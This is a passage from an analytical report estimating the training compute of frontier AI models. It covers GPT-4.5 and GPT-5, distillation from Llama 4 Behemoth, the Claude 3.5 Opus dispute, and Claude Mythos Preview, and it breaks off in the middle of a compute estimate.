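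If anything, the hardware estimate could be low. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the run and that OpenAI had to train across several. An estimate that relies on one site could miss chips elsewhere.

Epoch AI seems to have based its earlier estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4×10^25 FLOP, on benchmark scores. That estimate would mean GPT-4.5 used only 1.3 times as much training compute as GPT-5, a gap well within the method's average error of 2.2 times. The case that GPT-5 used less compute therefore depends mainly on what is known about GPT-4.5's cluster.

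The case that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is fairly strong. Even the low column, which assumes 30% utilization, gives 9.2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, just above the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. The ranges overlap if GPT-5 was trained on 100 trillion tokens, but with a middling amount of RL its total would still be about half of GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's judgment that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more seems about right.

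### Why OpenAI could use less

Epoch AI explains the drop in training compute by comparing how much an extra unit of compute improved the model at each stage. When post-training was 1% of training compute, tripling it added only about 2% to the total, while tripling pretraining nearly tripled the total. Epoch AI judged that with the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining, so a company short of chips would choose to scale up post-training.

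Its rough estimate that the new techniques could replace nine tenths of pretraining compute fits the two models reasonably well. A tenth of GPT-4.5's compute is 2.1×10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5's pretraining took perhaps 3×10^25. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 should have somewhat outperformed GPT-4.5, and it did on tasks such as coding and search. However, the estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

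These techniques let OpenAI get by with less compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't also use them on a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it had neither the time nor the compute for the necessary experiments. Every RL trial takes longer and costs more with a larger model. API prices give some idea of the difference. According to Lockwood, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which were 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o.

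OpenAI could also have kept the smaller model and added RL until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. That would have taken about 1.8×10^26 FLOP of RL, nine times the amount in the median estimate. At 10% utilization, that is roughly 500 million H100-hours, or $1 billion at $2 an hour. Epoch AI also doubts that OpenAI had enough suitable RL tasks, which take time to design and collect.

OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 with less compute to keep it cheap to run. Epoch AI gives this explanation less weight, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one.

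OpenAI was also in a hurry. Many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 began as an attempt to build one. Anthropic's models were also ahead in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

A much larger pretraining run wasn't a realistic alternative. Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP, about half the full hundredfold step, would need at least 200,000 chips. That many H100s running at 40% utilization would take nearly five months. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025, and Epoch AI has since put the figure at the equivalent of 386,000 H100s. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

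At the industry trend of fivefold growth a year, training compute takes almost three years to grow a hundredfold, so a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute was due around the start of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 months after GPT-4, so a hundredfold increase by then would have been ahead of the trend.

### Why Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary

The savings depended on RL being a small part of total training compute. If GPT-5 already used 2×10^25 FLOP of RL out of 5×10^25, tripling the RL again would raise the total by 80%, not 2%. Once RL made up most of the total, which Epoch AI expected within about a year, further gains would again require larger training runs.

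OpenAI would also have far more chips. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised well over a million by the end of 2025, though Epoch AI suspected that the number included older chips. Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said that a shortage of good pretraining data or RL tasks could prevent that. You told Transformer that he didn't expect a pretraining run to reach the next big milestone, 10^27 FLOP, until 2027. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can check Epoch's forecast only against indirect evidence.

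### Research compute rose while the final run shrank

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. The total combines $3 billion that press reports described as training compute with an estimated $2 billion for research. The research figure is less certain, because the reports gave a cost of $1 billion spread over "multiple years" and Epoch AI assumed that this meant $1 billion in each of two years. If it meant four years, research would come to $4 billion and the total to $7 billion.

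Projections reported in the press implied that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. That would be 80% more than in 2024, or 30% more if the 2024 figure was really $7 billion. Actual spending was probably slightly lower. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion, and about half of its compute that year went to R&D, which suggests roughly $8 billion.

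GPT-5's final run was a small part of this. Its 3×10^25 FLOP of pretraining would take 21 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, and its 2×10^25 FLOP of RL would take another 56 million at 10%. At $2 an hour, the total would cost about $155 million, compared with $370 million for the 185 million hours in the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-5's run used about a quarter as many FLOP as GPT-4.5's but cost about two fifths as much, because more of it was RL, which has lower utilization.

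*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tries to estimate what GPT-5 cost to develop, assuming that work on it began after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In the four months between the two releases, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D, including salaries. The final training run would be about 3% of that.

They call the calculation illustrative because the cost of research can't be assigned precisely to one model. GPT-5 relied on methods that OpenAI had developed for o1 and o3, so part of the cost of those models arguably belongs to GPT-5. But some of the $5 billion must have gone to later models. It is also unclear whether to include failed experiments that didn't change how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

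Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less. That is plausible, but Epoch inferred it from annual budgets that also covered other models. Final-run compute is better for ranking models because it is clearer what to count. Total development compute is closer to what a company needs to produce a leading model for the first time.

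### The share that goes into final runs

OpenAI's 2024 figures did not show whether other companies also use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu could check this for MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published most of their models and disclosed their R&D compute spending.

They first matched each company's spending to the models it released, shifting the dates by a quarter because a company pays for training some months before release. They paired MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its 2025 releases, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025. They took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the database had no good figure, and converted the FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. If a company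 released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's compute only once.

They repeated the calculation 50,000 times to get error ranges, randomly drawing values for utilization, price and any uncertain FLOP counts. In each repetition, they used the same hourly price for every model and treated utilization as shared across models too. So if the assumed price is too low, it is too low for all of a company's models, and the errors don't cancel out.

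| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final training runs made up less than half of spending at all three companies, although OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times either of the others.

The exact percentages are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound, since the research behind Hailuo is still counted in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers computing services bought from other companies but not research run on its own hardware.

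OpenAI's 9.6% depends just as heavily on GPT-4.5. The middle estimate for that run, $390 million, is about four fifths of what OpenAI spent on all the final runs in the sample. Without GPT-4.5, OpenAI's share would be around 2%. A company's percentage in a given year therefore depends a lot on whether it finished a big run that year.

These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between trials. Suppose final runs take 10% of spending and achieve 30% utilization, while everything else achieves 15%. Final runs would then account for 18% of the FLOP.

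Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier devote a larger share of their budgets to final runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax's share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. They drew no firm conclusion because they had only three companies to compare and the error ranges were wide.

### Company-wide compute is not the size of a run

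Developers now disclose less about individual models, but estimates of each developer's total compute have improved. OpenAI reports that the data centers it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips perform more computation per watt, so computing capacity grew faster than power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million over those two years.

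Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's summary page *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the industry-wide growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter.

| Measure | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's power capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 3× |
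| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | 4× |
| OpenAI's compute spending, as of November 2026 | 3× |
| Anthropic's compute spending, as of November 2026 | 4× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |

The growth in OpenAI's computing power is close to the four to five times a year usually quoted for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes the similarity, but adds that data on closed models has been limited since early 2025. The similarity is not enough to assume that the largest run grows in step with the company's total computing power.

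A company's total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled during 2025, but GPT-5, released that August, was trained with about a quarter of the compute used for GPT-4.5, released in February. At the end of 2025, xAI (now part of SpaceX) had the least compute of the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks, about a third as much as OpenAI, yet it had trained Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate.

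A company's total compute includes what it uses to serve customers, and the share used for that changes over time. R&D accounted for about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but around half in 2025. If total compute quadrupled in that time, R&D compute grew less than threefold. At Anthropic, R&D accounted for $4.1 billion of the $6.8 billion spent on compute in 2025, or 60%, according to Epoch AI.

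A company can use its R&D compute for many small jobs or a few large ones. Epoch AI notes that a fleet equivalent to a million H100s could handle dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The size of a company's fleet therefore doesn't show how many chips it used for its largest run, or for how long.

Dollar figures have further problems. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, so part of the growth in spending bought no additional computing. Accounting differs between companies. Anthropic pays for the compute when a cloud provider such as Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, but OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's compute under a similar arrangement. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding such compute could change a company's total by 10 to 25%.

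A company's total compute still sets a rough upper limit on the size of its training runs. If OpenAI had used its entire fleet at the end of 2025 for one training run, it could have performed about 6×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. GPT-5's training run was probably more than 100 times smaller.

### New names on an old base

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 assumes that both were new runs. In *TPUv7*, a November 2025 article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. They evidently didn't count GPT-4.5 as broadly deployed. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* counted GPT-4.5 but, like *TPUv7*, left out GPT-5.

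If both are right, GPT-5 may be GPT-4o's base model with a lot more training on top. The compute estimates are consistent with this, since Epoch AI put GPT-4o at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, close to the 3×10^25 it assumed for GPT-5's pretraining. But neither article rules out a smaller new pretraining run, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed either possibility.

It is just as hard to tell which later releases share a base model. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 within a year. Sevilla and colleagues at first assumed that GPT-5.2 was based on GPT-5. They concluded that it might have a different base after noticing its later knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends) and reports of a new architecture. A later cutoff alone is weak evidence, since a developer can continue training an old base on newer text.

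| Release | Date | Estimated total (FLOP) | New full-scale pretraining run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1×10^26 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5×10^25 | Probably not |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | No estimate here | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No estimate here | Yes |

OpenAI's training compute rose tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and then fell by three quarters for GPT-5, if each named model is counted. Counting only new pretraining runs excludes GPT-5, which came between GPT-4.5 and the next such run, and shows compute rising at each step up to GPT-4.5.

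Epoch AI's rule is to count only new training runs, which would exclude GPT-5 if it reused GPT-4o's base. Outsiders often can't apply this rule. Despite it, Epoch AI listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3 separately among 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It thought o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but couldn't tell which one.

A new model name doesn't reliably indicate a new training run, because a company can rename a model after any amount of extra training. Requiring new pretraining is a better test, but it can exclude a lot of compute used to update existing models. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending, it allowed for updates to GPT-4o that used anywhere from 1% to 100% as much compute as the original training run.

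One alternative is to count a release as a new run if the developer has added at least as much compute as the base model took. This would exclude minor updates and include a long RL run on an old base. If GPT-5 reused a base, it would not qualify at the median estimate, where RL took two thirds as much compute as pretraining, but it would qualify at the upper end of Epoch AI's range, where RL took twice as much as pretraining.

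## Llama 4 Behemoth and the reported Claude 3.5 Opus: models used as teachers

A developer can also keep a model's training compute low by having a larger model teach it. The smaller model's total then leaves out most of the compute used to produce it. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and Scout and previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, the much larger model that taught them. Maverick's own training took about 2×10^24 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's. Adding Behemoth's training brings the total to more than 5×10^25 FLOP, slightly above the median estimate for GPT-5.

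### How Behemoth taught Maverick

In ordinary pretraining, the algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows. Distillation can also compare it with the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. If a sentence begins "The cat sat on the", the text provides only one next word, perhaps "mat". The teacher's probabilities also show that "sofa" would have been reasonable and "although" would not, so the student learns more from each token. Developers call the actual token a hard target and the probabilities soft targets. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company trained Maverick on both and varied their relative weight during the run.

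To produce soft targets, the developer has to run the teacher over the student's training text. This takes about 2 FLOP per active teacher parameter per token. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters (out of nearly 2 trillion in total) and Maverick has 17 billion. Running Behemoth on a token therefore takes more than five times as many FLOP as training Maverick on it.

Meta avoided most of this computation through codistillation, in which the student learns from predictions the teacher makes during its own pretraining. Behemoth had to make those predictions anyway, and Meta reused them as targets for most of Maverick's data. Meta ran Behemoth separately only on new data it had added for Maverick.

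Meta credited Behemoth with improving both smaller models, Scout and Maverick, but described codistillation only for Maverick. *Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), also includes Scout among the students.

### What became of Behemoth

Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced it. In May 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model and that its release had slipped to June and then to "fall or later". In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed the release because of disappointing internal results. Testing reportedly stopped once Meta had set up its new Superintelligence Lab. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* carried the story and a Meta spokesperson's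 reply that the company had not released everything it had developed in the past. Meta's next model, Muse Spark, appeared about a year after Llama 4 and was a closed model, according to *Life After Llama*.

Patel and his co-authors called Behemoth a failed run. They thought Meta had made several mistakes, including changing its source of web data and its method of assigning tokens to experts partway through training. Meta had also split long texts into blocks to save memory, which made it harder for the model to follow a chain of reasoning from one block to the next. Meta could still distill Behemoth's predictions into smaller models that lacked some of these flaws.

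Behemoth is hard to classify. Lockwood says in *Llama 4* that Meta aborted Behemoth because it performed poorly, and abandoned models normally count as development compute. But Meta used Behemoth's predictions to train at least one model that anyone could download.

### Three totals for one model

Maverick's own pretraining is the easiest part to calculate:

6 × (1.7×10^10) × (2.2×10^13) = 2.2×10^24 FLOP

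The 22 trillion tokens come from Meta's documentation, which is reproduced in the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Meta also disclosed 2.38 million H100-hours for Maverick, so each chip averaged about 26% of its peak 16-bit speed, which is a little low but plausible. Scout, with the same number of active parameters, used 40 trillion tokens and 5.0 million H100-hours. Its training took 4.1×10^24 FLOP, and the chips averaged 23% of their peak.

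The same formula gives Behemoth's pretraining:

6 × (2.88×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 5.2×10^25 FLOP

This matches Epoch AI's preliminary estimate. Meta said it had used about 32,000 chips, each performing 3.9×10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, the run would have taken 48 days.

The token count is the least certain input. In a passage about Behemoth, Meta said the overall data mixture contained "more than 30 trillion tokens". *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title as Meta's announcement, treats this figure as context for Behemoth and warns against confusing it with the smaller models' token counts. Patel and colleagues believed that Behemoth needed far more data, apparently three to four times the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. That would put its pretraining at 7.8×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP. Meta also trained Behemoth with what it called large-scale RL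 but didn't disclose the compute used.

Scoring is harder to pin down. If Behemoth had scored all of Maverick's data in a separate pass, this would have taken:

2 × (2.88×10^11) × (2.2×10^13) = 1.3×10^25 FLOP

Because codistillation covered the majority of the data, the extra scoring must have taken less than half of this, or at most 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Maverick's chip-hours suggest an even lower figure. At the speed Meta reported for Behemoth, Maverick's 2.38 million chip-hours would yield 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Subtracting Maverick's own training leaves enough for Behemoth to score only about 2 trillion tokens. Either Meta added little new data, or it left the scoring out of the disclosed hours.

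| What the total includes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Maverick's own pretraining | 2.2×10^24 |
| Maverick's pretraining and extra scoring by Behemoth | 2.2×10^24 to 8.6×10^24 |
| The same, if Behemoth had scored every token separately | 1.5×10^25 |
| Maverick's pretraining, extra scoring and Behemoth's pretraining | 5.4×10^25 to 6.0×10^25 |

The last row includes only the extra scoring, because Behemoth's pretraining total already covers the predictions Meta reused. The row probably overstates Behemoth's contribution, since Maverick could learn only from the training Behemoth had already completed. Any compute Meta used on Behemoth after releasing Maverick shouldn't count toward Maverick under any rule.

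Meta had reported scoring separately for an earlier pair of models, which lets readers include or exclude it. Meta's September 2024 model card, *Llama 3.2 1B*, lists 833,000 H100-hours for training and another 86,000 for generating the probabilities from the two teachers, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. At 40% utilization, 86,000 hours would be enough for the 70B model to score about 0.9 trillion tokens, or for the 8B model to score nearly 8 trillion. The students trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, so the 8B model probably did most of the scoring, or Meta used the teachers on only part of the data.

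### Teachers that write

A teacher can also write new text for the student to train on. If Behemoth had written 1 trillion tokens, this would have taken:

2 × (2.88×10^11) × (1×10^12) = 5.8×10^23 FLOP

That is about a quarter of the compute for Maverick's pretraining and less than a twentieth of the compute needed to score all 22 trillion tokens. A teacher uses the same number of FLOP to generate a token as to score one, but a student usually trains on far more existing text than a teacher could generate for it.

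The gap is smaller in chip-hours because writing uses chips less efficiently. If writing runs at 5% utilization and scoring at 40%, as in the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example, writing 1 trillion tokens would take 3.2 million H100-hours, more than Maverick's entire pretraining. Scoring 22 trillion tokens would take 8.9 million.

Developers also discard much of a teacher's output. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers use a model to generate many solutions to a programming task and keep only those that pass a set of tests. If a developer kept a tenth of the tokens, a teacher of Behemoth's size would need 5.8×10^24 FLOP to produce 1 trillion usable tokens.

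### One teacher, several students

If Behemoth taught both Maverick and Scout, adding its pretraining compute to each student's total and also listing it separately would count the same compute three times. The table below compares this method with dividing Behemoth's compute equally between the students. It leaves out extra scoring and gives all amounts in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Own pretraining | With all of Behemoth's | With half of Behemoth's |
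|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | 5.2 | 5.2 | Divided between the students |
| Maverick | 0.2 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Scout | 0.4 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Sum | 5.8 | 16.2 | 5.8 |

Giving each student the teacher's full compute nearly triples the sum and places both students above Behemoth. Under this rule, a student always ranks above its teacher, so a company could set a new record by distilling the world's largest model into one small enough to run on a phone.

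Splitting Behemoth's compute equally among its students counts it only once, but each share shrinks when Meta trains another student. A third student would cut Maverick's share from 2.6×10^25 to 1.7×10^25 FLOP, even if Meta had finished Maverick long before. Meta could instead divide the compute in proportion to the number of tokens each student trained on. The totals, including each student's own training, would then be 2.1×10^25 FLOP for Maverick and 3.8×10^25 for Scout. This assumes that both learned from Behemoth throughout their training, which Meta hasn't said about Scout.

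*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a student performs depending on how a developer divides compute between the student and its teacher. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a level of compute that grows with the student's size. The results also suggest that a developer who would have to train a teacher for a single student should use the compute to train the student directly. A developer that trains a very large teacher therefore usually has uses for it beyond training one student. Meta, for instance, had presented Behemoth as a leading model in its own right.

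Another approach is to estimate how much compute the student would have needed without a teacher. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold, which would mean treating Maverick as a model of up to 2.2×10^25 FLOP. The tenfold figure rests partly on students with a tenth of their teachers' parameters, which isn't the same as needing a tenth of the training compute. In one set of experiments the paper cites, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. A saving of that size would put Maverick at 5.6×10^24 FLOP.

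Maverick's test results are consistent with a large saving in compute. Before fine-tuning, it scored 85.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 85.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 17 times as much compute to train. But Maverick also had a newer mixture-of-experts design and newer training data, so it isn't clear how much of the saving came from Behemoth.

When ranking the largest runs, it seems best to give a teacher its own entry, released or not, and to add to the student's total only the compute the teacher used to score or write its training data. This avoids double counting and the need to decide what share of the teacher's ability passed to the student. Behemoth would then be Meta's largest run up to April 2025, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8×10^25 FLOP. It would not have been the largest in the world, because Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 had used several times as much compute.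 Even the higher estimate for Behemoth, 1.0×10^26 FLOP, is about half of GPT-4.5's total.

Separate entries only work for teachers that outsiders know about. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "Incognito" model, which a developer trains above a legal compute threshold and never releases, but uses to train a student that falls below the threshold. Behemoth and Maverick fall on either side of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but Meta had publicly announced Behemoth. Anthropic has never published the size of the model that SemiAnalysis believed it had withheld.

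### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved version with the same name that October. It had also planned a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but removed mentions of it from its website. In November, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a Bloomberg report in which a spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision to show only available models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still planned to release Opus but wouldn't commit to a date.

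In December 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it had performed well. They said Anthropic had used it to write synthetic data and to judge answers in RL, which together with user data had greatly improved the "new" Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They thought selling Opus made little economic sense when a much cheaper model could learn from it. They named no source.

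Amodei seemed to contradict them a month later. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, contrary to some rumors, Anthropic had not trained 3.5 Sonnet "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial that Opus had produced training data for Sonnet.

The two statements may refer to different versions of Sonnet. Amodei said that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, roughly between January and April 2024. That fits the June version, but SemiAnalysis was writing about the October version, which presumably had more post-training after April. If Amodei meant only the June version, both accounts could be true.

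Amodei's wording makes this reading somewhat strained, because "in any way" is broad and the rumor he was answering was about the October version. He also compared Sonnet's current test results with DeepSeek's, and by January 2025 the current Sonnet was the October one. He was in a position to know how Anthropic had trained it, though he had a reason to stress how little Sonnet had cost, since he was arguing that DeepSeek's costs were not unusually low. His denial is better evidence than an unsourced report, but the dates he gave leave some doubt about the October version.

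Amodei didn't deny that 3.5 Opus existed. In the same essay, he wrote that AI companies sometimes use their spare chips to train larger models that aren't ready yet or that need more than one attempt.

Outside evidence can't settle whether Opus taught Sonnet:

- **Price and speed** depend on the model that answers customers. SemiAnalysis said that the cost of running Sonnet had barely changed with the October update, which suggests that it stayed about the same size. One would expect that whether or not a larger model had helped to train it.
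- **Training cost** has the same limitation. Amodei put Sonnet's at "a few $10M's". At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $20 million to $50 million would buy 1.4×10^25 to 3.6×10^25 FLOP. A separate teacher wouldn't be part of that figure.
- **Test scores** could provide a hint, because a distilled model should do better than its own compute would suggest. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores was 3.6×10^25 FLOP, at the top of the range implied by the cost. But such estimates are too imprecise to reveal a teacher, and better training methods would have the same effect.

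The dispute has little effect on Sonnet's total if that total excludes the teacher's training. A model as large as Behemoth could generate 100 billion tokens using 5.8×10^22 FLOP, less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate for Sonnet.

Opus could matter more for the record, depending mainly on how large it was, whatever Anthropic used it for. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0×10^25 FLOP, held the record throughout 2024. If Anthropic completed 3.5 Opus that year with at least 1.4 times Sonnet's estimated compute, it would have passed that mark. With three to five times Sonnet's compute, it would have reached 1.1×10^26 to 1.8×10^26 FLOP. Counting only models that companies had made public would then partly explain the record's fourteen-month pause. Since nobody has published Opus's size or training compute, the ranking can't include it and can only note that it may be missing.

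### Students of another company's model

Companies also train on the outputs of models they don't own, as Nvidia did with DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft with o3-mini. Orca, an earlier Microsoft model with 13 billion parameters, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Patel and colleagues, synthetic data from GPT-4 was one of the main reasons many open and Chinese models caught up so quickly. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

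In such cases, the student's developer pays for the teacher's answers, and the price limits how many it can buy. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000 and 1 trillion would cost $15 million. Companies that sell access also generally provide only text, not the full set of probabilities, so a customer can't have a rival's model score its pretraining data the way Behemoth scored Maverick's. A teacher as large as Behemoth would use 5.8×10^21 FLOP to generate 10 billion tokens. A consistent rule would include this compute in the student's total, since the developer could have run its own model for the same purpose, but including it would rarely change a ranking.

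Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would change the ranking a great deal. Orca's total would include at least GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP, placing it above Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI puts at 1.6×10^25. It would also be hard to decide which teachers to count. The web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text, so nearly every new model learns something from older ones, and each model's total could include the compute of dozens of teachers.

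The origin of the training data is still worth recording, because a company that trained its model on a rival's outputs may not be able to produce an equally good one alone. Meta's license makes the origin easier to record when the outputs come from Llama. According to the Llama 3.2 model card, anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name.

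Disclosure is patchy even when the teacher and student belong to the same company. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM gave Meta no credit for disclosing the sources of its synthetic data, although Meta had named Behemoth as Maverick's teacher eight months earlier. Naming a teacher isn't quite the same as disclosing the sources of synthetic data, because a teacher that only scores existing text doesn't write any data. A developer could therefore list all its synthetic data accurately without mentioning a teacher that had scored trillions of tokens.

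## Claude Mythos Preview: a model in use before it was released

Anthropic said almost nothing about Claude 3.5 Opus, but in 2026 it published a long report on Claude Mythos Preview, another model it had decided not to sell to the public. Mythos Preview was more capable than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic's staff had been using it for six weeks when the company announced it. It may have taken more compute to train than Grok 4. Outside estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of two and a half, and it could have entered the ranking on any of four dates.

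### From internal use to general release

Most of the chronology comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's safety and capabilities. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, spent 24 hours testing a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026.

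Anthropic published the system card on April 7 and announced that it would not make the model generally available, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Instead, Anthropic started a program called Project Glasswing, which gave access to organizations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity.

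On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two have identical parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later, Anthropic suspended access to both models. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which archives the system card, attributes the suspension to a US government export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access.

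### One pretraining run or two

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 count as one training run under any rule. It is less clear whether they share a pretraining run with Mythos Preview. Anthropic called Mythos 5 "a new large language model", but it had used the same phrase for Mythos Preview. Its account of how it trained Mythos 5 doesn't mention the earlier model.

Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview have similar test scores. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with overlapping error ranges. Either a few more months of post-training or a new pretraining run could produce a gain of that size.

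The price, however, is weak evidence that Mythos 5 was pretrained separately from Mythos Preview. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, less than half its price for Mythos Preview. A smaller model would explain the difference and would need its own pretraining. But Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run the same model. It also set the earlier price for a small group of partners, when it may have had few suitable chips.

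A shared base is perhaps the simpler explanation, though the evidence is thin. It would mean that the public has been using a model built on Mythos Preview's pretraining run since June. Otherwise, no model built on that run has been released to the public.

Neither system card's section on training gives the compute, the number of chips or the length of the run. Both describe training on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by "substantial post-training". *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

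### Two estimates from the chip supply

The best-known outside estimate of Mythos's training compute predates the model's announcement. In early April, when people outside Anthropic already knew the name Mythos, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of his best guesses about the state of the field. He speculated that Anthropic had trained the model with around 10^27 FLOP, judging by the company's overall supply of compute. He later lowered this to about 5×10^26 and showed his calculation.

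He started from Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic. In November 2025 it had about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which together could perform up to 1.7×10^27 FLOP a month in 8-bit arithmetic. Greenblatt supposed that Anthropic had used a third of the cluster for three months at 30% utilization:

(1.7×10^27) × 3 × 1/3 × 0.30 = 5×10^26 FLOP

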